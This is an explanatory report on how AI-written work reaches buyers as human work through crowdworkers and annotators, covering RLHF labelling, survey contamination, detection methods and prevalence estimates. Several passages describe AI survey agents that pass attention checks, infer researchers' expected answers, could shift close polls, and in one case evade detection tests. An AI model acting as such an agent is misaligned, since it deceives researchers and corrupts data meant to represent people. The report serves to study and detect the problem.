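# Oversight when AI outputs pass through human intermediaries

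## How AI-written work comes to be presented as human work

Companies, universities and public bodies pay people to write answers, rate chatbot replies, fill in questionnaires and give expert opinions. A chatbot could often do a passable job for less money, but these buyers need the work to come from a person because they will use it to check a machine independently, to train one, or as evidence of what people think. Some of the people they pay now have an AI do part or all of the work and submit the result as their own, so the buyer records AI output as human work.

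Provenance is the record of who or what produced a piece of work, and with which tools. A human intermediary is a person who delivers work under their own name or account, whether or not an AI produced it. Crowdworkers are intermediaries paid per task on online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Annotators label data, write example answers, rank AI responses or write grading criteria for AI developers. They usually work through a data vendor, a company such as Scale AI or Mercor that hires them and sells their work. Ghostwriters, freelancers, consultants and lawyers can be intermediaries too.

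### What buyers use human work for

The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) put AI developers' spending on training data at more than $10 billion for 2025, a rough figure from investors and industry insiders. Part of that money buys example answers for a model to imitate. Mascarenhas, in *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers*, gives professionals' answers to complex maths or law questions as the typical product. Part buys preference labels, which are judgements that one reply is better than another. A growing part buys rubrics, which are checklists of what a good reply must contain. In a medical test that OpenAI released, a reply to a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and start CPR, and is graded on 16 further criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that a single one can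 take ten hours or more.

Developers also need people to measure what a model can do. Experts write test questions, and this is getting harder. A linguist told The Information in 2025 that he used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed, but only one or two with GPT-5. Other people take the same tests to provide a human baseline, which the developer compares with the model's score, or grade answers that no program can mark.

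Academic researchers buy much the same things in smaller amounts. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. In that group, 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate the output of AI models, 38 to train models, 35 to study behaviour or cognition, and 33 to survey opinions. Outside research, a client who commissions a consultant's report or a legal brief is buying a named person's judgement.

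How much the buyer loses when an AI does the work depends on the role the human was meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may (1) extend the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, (2) supply independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or (3) have some authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the wider population. An AI that reliably reproduced the designers' judgements could fill the first role, and failing to disclose it would do modest harm. The loss is greater when the buyer wanted independent evidence, because labels from the model under test, or from a closely related model, give the designers little information they could not have got from the model directly. The loss is greatest when annotators were meant to have authority,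 because even a chatbot that chooses sensibly does not represent anyone.

### One task, from the developer and back

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) describes one such job, drawing on internal documents. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI runs a user's prompt through a filter meant to remove personal details, then shows it on a contractor's dashboard without the username. The contractor who picks the task writes a summary of what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. OpenAI uses the ratings to improve the chatbot's future replies, for instance by making them less sycophantic.

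There is usually a vendor between the developer and the contractor. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox for a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), worked for Mercor, and some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a Verge feature that beSpacific excerpted. Sometimes there are two vendors. In early 2024, Scale AI, which itself supplies AI companies, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. The worker may not know who the customer is. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that annotators in Kenya worked for the platform Remotasks without knowing that it belonged to Scale AI, on projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

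The standard way to turn ratings into a better chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne sets out its simplest form in four steps:

1. Annotators rank several replies to the same prompt.
2. Where more than one person has judged the same replies, the developer combines the rankings, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a second model on the rankings. This reward model learns to give any reply a score that predicts how people would have ranked it.
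4. The developer adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds of trial and error, so that it produces more of the replies that score highly.

From the third step on, the reward model replaces the annotators. It scores huge numbers of replies that no person reads, so a label influences far more than the comparison it came from. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the rankings, but they depend on the same labels.

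### Where the record of origin disappears

Suppose the contractor, instead of weighing the replies, pastes them into another chatbot, asks which is best and why, and copies its answer into the dashboard. The contractor's chat history shows the exchange, and the company that runs the second chatbot may have a log of it. But the dashboard receives only some text and a rating under the contractor's account, so the record of the chatbot's role is lost before the work reaches the vendor or the developer.

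A photograph's file can store data about its origin, but this method is of very limited use for text because language models output raw text rather than files, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out. A rating carries even less information about its origin, since a click on "reply B" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. The vendor and the developer also cannot reliably work out afterwards how the work was produced. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that style alone cannot establish how a document was written, since people sometimes write like models and can revise AI prose until it reads like their own. It recommends keeping evidence during the work through draft histories, notes or supervised writing, all of which someone has to set up in advance.

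The later hand-offs make the problem worse because each one gives the work a more trusted label. The vendor sells the rating as an expert's, and the developer stores it as a human preference. An experiment on AI research agents shows how easily a doubt can be lost between two steps. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of web pages that all repeated an invented claim and traced back to one weak source. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the sourcing directly, it identified the weak origin in 97 of 100 cases. When the next step in the chain received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers presented the claim as established. That number fell to 3 when the next step also received GPT-4o's assessment of the sourcing. The parallel with human contractors is loose, but if anything the human chain is more likely to lose the information, because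 the contractor may never have recorded that an AI did the work.

Jiao and colleagues use "laundering" for the failure in which several pages repeat one weak source and so appear to confirm it independently. Others use the word for AI output with a false human origin. *Alarming rise of AI music copyright laundering* (Owsinski, 2025) applies it to services that "humanize" AI-made songs just enough for them to pass as a person's work and earn royalties. In money laundering, criminals pass illicit funds through legitimate businesses to make the money look legitimately earned. The term describes the mechanism well, since a developer that pays people to check its model may get the model's own output back and count it as a second opinion. But it often misrepresents the motive, because money launderers knowingly hide a crime.

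### Why no one has to intend a deception

Often nobody has told workers whether they may use AI. In the first study in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts and gave them no instruction about AI. The researchers warn against treating AI use as cheating, and ask whether text that someone has run through a spellchecker should count as "synthetic". Researchers also use AI when they are the respondents. Nine of the 155 respondents to a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it. The survey had no rule against this, and we know about the nine only because they reported it themselves.

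People also keep quiet about using AI for reasons that have little to do with defrauding a buyer. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, has the AI imitate their writing style and does not tell colleagues because "there's a bit of stigma around it". The worker half believes this use of AI is legitimate, and maintains that the language and observations were their own to begin with.

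Some researchers who buy crowdsourced answers also leave no record that AI may have written them. Among the 44 researchers in the crowdsourcing survey who had noticed AI-generated answers in their data, 27.3% had kept such answers with a label, and 13.6% had kept them with no special treatment. Anyone who later reuses the unlabelled data will take it for human writing, even though the researcher who collected it had doubts.

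Some concealment is deliberate. Mercor's contracts forbid the use of language models to complete projects, and a contractor who knows that and pastes in model output anyway is deceiving the company. In the creative industries, copyright law gives producers a financial reason to hide the AI's part. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, notes that US courts and the Copyright Office protect only works with a human author.

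### Degrees of AI involvement

"Used AI" can mean anything from having a comma corrected to having an AI fill in a questionnaire that no person read. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of use. In partial mediation, a participant uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, for some aspects of a task. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study with little or no human oversight. They stress that the two lie on a continuum with no clear cut-offs, so the rows below are only points along it.

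| Degree | What the AI does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and polishing | Translates the instructions or tidies the wording | Forms the answer |
| Partial assistance | Suggests ideas, drafts passages, advises on strategy | Chooses, edits and combines |
| A whole answer from a chatbot | Writes the answer from the pasted instructions | Copies, pastes and submits |
| AI agent | Opens the pages, clicks through the consent form, answers every question | Starts the agent and perhaps helps it past a bot check |

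Rilla and colleagues class all of the first three rows as partial mediation, which can mislead. If the whole job is one summary, a worker who pastes in a chatbot's summary has contributed nothing to the content, yet the case doesn't count as full delegation because a person was at the keyboard. From here on, "AI assistance" means that AI output answered, or materially contributed to, part of the task. This definition is more practical for counting cases, and it includes the pasted summary but excludes the spellchecker.

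Even that line does not settle what is acceptable. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, lists kinds of work that lie between a wholly human text and one a machine generates on request, including documentary research, discussion of arguments, source checking and data analysis, and objects that asking only who polished the final version hides all of them. A respondent who thinks in Turkish and has a chatbot put the answer into English has still given their own opinion. That may be good enough for a poll, but the translation ruins the data for a study of how people phrase things. Buyers set very different rules. Rilla and colleagues give translation as an example of innocent use, while the OpenAI project documents that Cox obtained bar contractors who check other contractors' work from using even AI translation or the writing aid Grammarly.

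Spillover, the third category described by Rilla and colleagues, can occur without any AI in the answer. A participant in an economic game may cooperate less because they suspect the other player is a bot, or may avoid phrases that sound machine-made. A perfect record of provenance would correctly show this participant's answers as entirely human, but they would still differ from the answers the same person would have given before chatbots.

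### The piece-rate incentive

Crowdwork usually pays by the piece, so workers who use a chatbot to finish faster earn more per hour. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract and estimated, conservatively, that each summary would take four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. If a chatbot cut that to one minute (an illustrative figure), the same worker would make $60 an hour. The buyer would still pay $1, but for a text it could have got directly from the chatbot, probably for less.

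Presenting AI-written work as human work takes very little effort. The researchers produced AI summaries for comparison by giving ChatGPT the instructions from the MTurk task as the prompt, and their keystroke logs showed that workers often copied those instructions too. Instructions for any writing task are likely to work as a prompt if they are clear enough for a stranger to follow.

Low pay and time limits also give workers a reason to use AI. Privacy International reports annotation rates as low as $2 an hour in Kenya, compared with $10 to $25 in the United States, and timers that return unfinished tasks to the pool for someone else to claim. Workers also spend unpaid hours looking for jobs and taking qualifying tests, so they earn less per hour than the piece rate implies, and saving time on each task matters more.

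Highly paid experts face a weaker version of the incentive. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for professionals who train AI models. Someone paid by the hour earns nothing extra by finishing a task sooner, unless they bill for time they did not work. A chatbot does save them effort, which still matters to the people Bianet describes, some of whom do this work after a full day at another job.

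With AI agents, a worker's earnings are no longer limited by their own time. Rilla and colleagues note that one person can run agents in several studies at once. Ten agents on one-dollar tasks, each taking the full four minutes, would earn $150 an hour as long as the platform didn't detect them.

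## Four views of the problem

Ten agents earning $150 an hour could be a disaster for survey research, a nuisance on a few badly run platforms, or no problem if their answers are good enough. Researchers have defended versions of all three positions. On the human-only view, AI must not be used for work that someone buys as human work. Holders of the overstated-risk view share that aim but think the evidence doesn't yet justify the alarm. Holders of the output-quality view judge the work by how good it is, and holders of the accountability view require a named person to answer for it, whatever tools that person used.

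### The human-only view

Survey researchers have long judged respondents by whether their answers make sense. Someone who clicks at random will contradict themselves or fail an attention check, such as a question that tells them which answer to pick. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, argues that coherent answers no longer show that a person gave them. An AI agent he built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

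Westwood's argument holds even if such agents are rare, because of the kind of error they introduce. Inattentive people and older bots answer more or less at random, which makes a real effect harder to find. A newer agent can infer what the researcher expects and answer accordingly. Westwood tested his agent on an experiment about a US military strike on a country that is a democracy in one version and not in the other. The agent supported striking the non-democracy 57% of the time and the democracy 23% of the time, a gap of 34 points. In a version with human respondents, published in 2019, the gap was 9 points (50% against 41%).

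If agents like this make up a tenth of a sample and are spread evenly over the two versions, the measured gap is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34, or 11.5 points. If random clickers made up that tenth instead, their gap would be about zero and the researcher would measure 8.1 points. A researcher has less reason to look for the agents than for the clickers, because the agents strengthen the expected result.

Close polls are especially sensitive. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. He calculated that between 10 and 52 agents instructed to favour one candidate could have changed who was ahead. The agents would first need accounts on a survey panel (a pool of registered respondents) and would then have to be picked for the poll. He thinks polls that sample people by phone number or postal address are probably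 immune. He doesn't claim that agents dominate online panels, and he doubts that anyone will be able to count them exactly.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, argue for keeping agents out of surveys even if their answers looked perfect, because an agent can write fluently about a product, such as a shampoo, that it has never used. Officials use surveys to detect changes in vaccine hesitancy or housing stress, which an agent can only guess at from what it has read. They do not want a ban on AI everywhere, and they think that people working with openly disclosed agents may sometimes do better than either alone. They also warn that strict identity checks would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry. These groups are among the people online surveys were most useful for reaching.

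Some buyers of crowdwork reject any use of AI in it. Of 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use in crowdwork is acceptable, 14 answered "never". Many of them argued that a researcher who is content with AI output has no reason to hire a crowd.

### The overstated-risk view

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply to Westwood. They submitted it on 27 February 2026 to PNAS, which had published his paper. PNAS rejected it on 22 May, and they posted it online as submitted. One of the five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise the company. They declare both ties, which matter because Prolific sells access to survey respondents and gains if researchers keep trusting online panels.

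They accept that Westwood's concerns are legitimate, but say that he and others run together three different things:

- a person uses a chatbot to help with some answers, typically the open-ended ones;
- a person gives an agent a link to a survey, and the agent completes it;
- an agent lives on a managed panel with no human involved, keeps up an account and takes survey after survey.

In their account, Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey when someone hands it the link, and then drew conclusions about whole panels. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each member, check devices and look for odd patterns across many surveys. An agent would have to build a believable history on these platforms and avoid all of those checks, and Westwood never tested whether one could.

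They also object to an audit of one platform that Westwood published with Samuel Frederick, because they see no sign that the two applied the known measures against AI help before counting suspect answers. If the two did not, a researcher who takes routine precautions would see less AI use than the audit found. The type of task also matters. Some of the best-known high estimates come from tasks that are easy to give to an AI, such as the summaries of medical abstracts described earlier, where the instructions also work as a prompt. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-heavy tasks at the highest risk, and supervised studies or those with identity checks at lower risk. The rate of AI use in a summarising task is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a multiple-choice poll.

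The complaint about secrecy is weaker. Rothschild and colleagues say that nobody can validate Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. Westwood states in his manuscript that he released the code for his analyses and for generating the answers, and held back only the scripts that enter answers into a live survey. Outsiders can rerun most of what he did, but they can't readily send his agent into a managed panel, which is the test his critics want. Prolific has a similar problem. Gordon led a study that found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Westwood declined to collaborate on it, citing Prolific's financial stake. He also objected that outsiders couldn't verify its claims because Prolific had not let them use its detection tool.

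Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, goes further than the joint reply. He considers chatbot help fairly common and easy to police, and calls the fully autonomous bot "largely imagined". He adds that Westwood never compared his agent with real people, so nobody knows whether it was human-like. Westwood had already conceded that he made no such comparison. His agent alone is enough to show that a machine can give coherent answers, but he would need the comparison to show that researchers can't tell the agent from real people. Gordon has a point there, because the agent knew about 75% of US state capitals, which is suspiciously good.

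### The output-quality view

For some jobs the buyer only wants correct labels. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and MTurk workers the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the position they took on a law. Measured against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers on average, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Two runs of the model also agreed with each other more often than the trained assistants did, but that means less than it seems to, because both runs can make the same mistake.

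Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make a stronger case because they don't assume that the human label is the right one. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and three PhD students (the authors themselves) then labelled the texts from the same written rules. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

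alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with the students. In the other seven studies, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

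Models and people also tended to disagree over the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the rules were unclear. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of rules, the students' own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The study's 165 crowdworkers agreed with the students much less than the recent models did. If that holds for other labelling jobs, a worker who secretly pastes the texts into a good model may deliver better labels than an honest worker.

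However, the three students had no training on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, and Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends checking for every new task whether a model beats trained non-experts. To run that check, a buyer who wants to rely on AI labels still needs a sample of labels known to come from people. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and added bot checks to keep their crowdworkers from using AI.

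A milder version of the view is that AI help isn't always cheating. Of the 120 researchers, 61 described cases where it could be partly acceptable. Twenty-two of them mentioned editing or grammar, and ten mentioned factual tasks. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) presents a method for catching workers who let a model do the job, but leaves separating harmful cheating from productive collaboration to future work. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) proposes building AI help into the work openly, through a "digital twin" of each worker that is meant to speed up the job and preserve the worker's own perspective.

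In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) ask when AI-assisted behaviour stops being pollution and becomes part of how people normally think and write. If most people now draft their opinions with a chatbot, a sample with no chatbot users would misrepresent them. But they point out that innocent help can distort data, because AI text varies less than human text and leans towards Western norms. Whether that matters depends on whether the researcher wants to know how people answer with their usual tools or what they think without them.

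### The accountability view

A client who pays for a legal brief relies on the lawyer who signs it, and that lawyer answers for any mistakes even if a junior colleague drafted it. On the accountability view, the same is true of an AI draft, provided the lawyer checks it. The client then doesn't have to reconstruct how the work was produced, which is often impossible.

Some academic authors already work this way. Velutharambath and colleagues say they used AI for editing, literature search and code, and that they reviewed and revised everything it produced. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5 help write the labelling rules for their 14 studies, then compared each part with the published article. Readers can't tell which rules began as AI text, but they know who vouches for them.

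Researchers seldom extend this idea to the crowdworkers they hire. Only ten of the 120 in the survey mentioned having workers verify AI drafts. Asked separately about the effects of AI-written answers, four of 127 suggested that AI use might be acceptable if the worker discloses it. One likely reason is that crowdworkers are hard to hold accountable, since the buyer usually knows only an account number and the worker may have only a dollar at stake.

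Holding the supplier to account is easier. Westwood wants researchers to ask panel companies how often they re-verify their members, how many surveys a member may take in a day, and whether anyone has reported a member for using AI. He would treat a company that can't or won't answer as high-risk. This kind of accountability supports the human-only view, because the company would be answering for whether a person is present.

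A signature doesn't prove that the signatory read the work. It gives a developer someone to blame if the work is bad, but not the independent check on its model that the developer paid for.

### Where the views part

Westwood and his critics both want survey answers to come from people. They disagree about facts, so better data could resolve their dispute. People who hold the output-quality and accountability views question whether some kinds of work need to come from people, and counting AI agents would not settle that question.

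How common AI agents are in surveys matters most to the overstated-risk view, since Westwood argues that even a few can do damage. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found that the share of respondents who failed their AI tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby go too far in reading this as significant penetration by bots of every major platform, because Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate, and a respondent who looks up or pastes answers might also fail. But the 41% on MTurk is hard to reconcile with Gordon's "largely imagined", even if some of those who failed were people.

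Rothschild and colleagues ask for evidence of harm from real surveys, and Zhang and colleagues supply one example. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than in-person participants did (2.33 against 0.86). Once the researchers removed the suspect answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. The question was almost bound to show an effect, though, since people who use AI on surveys presumably approve of it. The size of the bias on ordinary questions is still unclear.

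Detection and deterrence are closely linked. Westwood put the cost of an agent at about five cents for a survey that pays $1.50, which makes fraud very profitable. Gordon replies that platforms limit each person to one account and ban those they catch. Zhang and colleagues' results support Gordon for now. Their tests caught all the purpose-built agents whose designers had not seen the tests. One agent, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests, evaded detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby are not much reassured, because the cost of AI agents is falling fast. These arguments do not apply well to a person who gets a chatbot's help with a few answers, and the tests may miss such help. On the output-quality view, a buyer can ignore it and check the labels instead, at least where there is a right answer. Accountability deters only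 people who could lose a reputation or a licence.

Each view suits some purchases better than others. The table below has no row for the overstated-risk view because that view concerns where the buyer looks for people. It is most convincing for multiple-choice surveys on panels that verify their members.

| Use of human work | Best fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls and studies of behaviour | Human-only | The buyer wants to know what people think or do |
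| Human baselines for AI tests | Human-only | A score reached with AI help is not a human score |
| Factual labelling under clear rules | Output-quality | The buyer can check a sample against careful human coders |
| Legal briefs and consultants' reports | Accountability | The client relies on someone having checked the work |
| Preference labels for chatbots | Depends on the annotator's role | See below |

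Preference labels are the hardest to match to one view. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, as in the most modest of Coyne's three roles, the developer can compare their labels with the designers' and accept AI help that passes this check. If the labels are meant to show what users or a community prefer, they can be checked only against what those people say, and the human-only view fits better. A developer may well use the same ratings for both purposes.

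## How often crowdworkers use AI

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues designed their tests on seven survey platforms to catch AI agents. Workers who ask a chatbot about one or two questions are probably more common than agents, and estimates of the share of workers who do this range from about 1% to more than 80%.

Part of that spread comes from counting different things. Worker-level prevalence is the share of workers who used AI on at least one task, while submission-level prevalence is the share of submitted tasks in which a worker used AI. Suppose 100 workers complete 50 tasks each, and half of the workers use a chatbot on one task. Worker-level prevalence is 50%, and submission-level prevalence is 1% (50 tasks out of 5,000). The two figures are the same in a study where everyone does a single task, but the result then depends heavily on the task, the platform that supplied the workers, and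 how the researchers detected AI use.

### Medical summaries in 2023

In June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from 44 MTurk workers. They took the task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people summarise, which gave them human summaries written before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used 128 of the human summaries from the 2019 study and 320 new ones from ChatGPT. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries not used in training.

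The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written, so the result depends on the cut-off chosen. With a cut-off of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as AI-written. With a cut-off of 98%, 15 did (33%). The study's headline range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider because 46 summaries is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 61% for the 50% cut-off and from 20% to 45% for the 98% cut-off.

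The researchers checked the classifier against keystroke logs, which it had not used. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The other 41 involved some pasting, which is weak evidence of AI use on its own because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract they were summarising. But thirteen of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, and the classifier had flagged ten of those as AI-generated. Their text came from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot. Five typed summaries are too few to show that the classifier seldom mislabels human writing, but the logs are strong evidence that many of these workers used ChatGPT.

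Veselovsky and colleagues, including Andrew Gordon and David Rothschild, who later criticized Westwood, repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023. Among the 168 workers who received no instructions about AI, three methods of estimating AI use from the classifier's scores gave 33%, 35% and 35%, and GPTZero gave 28.5%. The classifier's results were again consistent with the keystroke logs. It flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% of the rest.

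*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also puts reported AI use in text-heavy crowdwork at about a third of workers. Since summarising is so easy to hand to a chatbot, the figure shows how many workers will use AI when the temptation is strong and nobody has told them not to.

### Requests and obstacles

Three weeks later the same team tested whether they could bring the figure down. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups of about 80. Some workers received no request about AI, some received an indirect request (to summarise "in your own words"), and some received a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The team also varied the obstacles to using AI, so some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw an image of it, and some worked on a page that blocked copying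 and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. The indirect request had no significant effect on this measure. Rothschild and his co-authors are therefore right that known precautions reduce AI use, but about one worker in six in this task still used AI despite a direct ban, a warning and a technical obstacle.

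The classifier was one of three measures, which gave different results. In the group with no request and no obstacle, the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%, while 15.8% of the workers admitted using AI and only 10.9% were caught by finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, or by pasting text that contained the extra blank lines ChatGPT's website added. The researchers designed this last measure as a minimum. Across the whole experiment it caught 31 people, and only 11 of them admitted using AI, even though the researchers had promised not to penalize them for admitting it.

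Workers who often used chatbots in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use one for the task, and younger workers were somewhat more likely to do so. Knowing that researchers were studying AI use on these platforms made no clear difference.

The summaries classed as AI-written kept more of the key terms that the team had marked in each abstract (who took part, what the treatment was, what happened), at 40.1% against 31.2% for those classed as human. They were also much more alike, averaging 45.6% on a score of how much wording two summaries of the same abstract share, against 27.1% for the human group. That is a reasonable trade for someone who only wants good summaries, but AI use defeated the purpose of the original 2019 study, which depended on knowing what people leave out.

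Among summaries that the classifier labelled human, those from workers who had been directly asked for human work kept fewer key terms (a drop of 6.2%). These workers may simply have written worse summaries without AI. But the classifier may also have missed some AI summaries in the other groups, which would have raised those groups' average.

### The same answers under different detectors

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) show in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* how much an estimate can depend on the detector. They asked four OpenAI models whether an AI had written each open-ended answer in seven surveys, four from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so they assumed that any answer flagged in the 2021 surveys was a false positive.

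We can use the older surveys to correct the newer figures. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human answers and catches every AI answer, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

For GPT-3.5 this gives (30.6 − 6.2) ÷ (100 − 6.2), or 26%.

| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
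| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

The four models' estimates of AI use range from 31% to 56% without the correction and from 20% to 32% with it. A researcher who ran GPT-4o on recent answers without older ones for comparison would have reported more than double the corrected figure.

The correction is rough. No detector catches every AI answer, and the missed ones would make the true share higher. The 2021 surveys also asked different questions, and two of them recruited people through Reddit and Craigslist, so their false-positive rates may not apply to the later surveys. In a second method, the researchers compared each answer with answers they had generated in advance. At the strictest setting, this method flagged only 2.1% of the newer answers. The same three surveys yield figures from 2% to 56%, depending on the method.

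### What workers admit

Asking people avoids false positives of this kind but relies on their honesty and memory. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024) describes the study in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article for Stanford's business school. The researchers surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised them that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Around a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% said they used it very often.

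The most common reason crowdworkers gave for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used it when a study's instructions were unclear. Some of this use would be just polishing, which does not count as AI assistance here. Newer Prolific members were more likely to report AI use, as were men, Black respondents, Republicans and people with a college education. Those who never used AI often said that doing so would be cheating, which suggests that some users had a reason not to report it.

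A more recent survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, recruited in July 2026, produced a much lower figure (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). When 504 of them were asked directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, 11.3% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, so they didn't have to reveal whether they had used AI. Each saw two lists of statements about their time on Prolific and reported only how many in each list were true. One list, chosen at random, also included the statement about AI. If including that statement raises the average count by 0.14, about 14% of workers counted it as true. The estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answers.

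The share of workers who have ever used AI is unlikely to have fallen from 34% to 14% while chatbots became more popular. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about help with open-ended questions, while Sehgal and colleagues asked about help to "complete" a study. A worker who once had a chatbot reword a sentence might say yes to the first question and no to the second. Workers may also forget that they used AI, and a list experiment can't correct for that, although it does protect people who would rather not say. Chat records from other workers on the same platform suggest that the true share is a good deal higher than 14%.

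### Surveys on Prolific and MTurk

The highest estimate comes from an ordinary opinion survey. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, with a mixture of multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They recruited from both Prolific and MTurk, and required a US address and an approval rate above 98% on each. The survey page recorded what participants copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if a participant did any of the following:

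- copied at least ten words from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere;
- pasted something at least once for every open-ended question;
- said at the end that they had used AI.

These rules flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%).

Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they had no independent record of who used AI. Their rules would flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor and pastes them in, but miss someone who sends a chatbot a screenshot and uses its answer for just one question. The rules also don't distinguish between using a chatbot to write an answer and using one to correct its grammar. These limitations could not plausibly explain the gap between 8% on one platform and 84% on the other, because the same rules applied to both.

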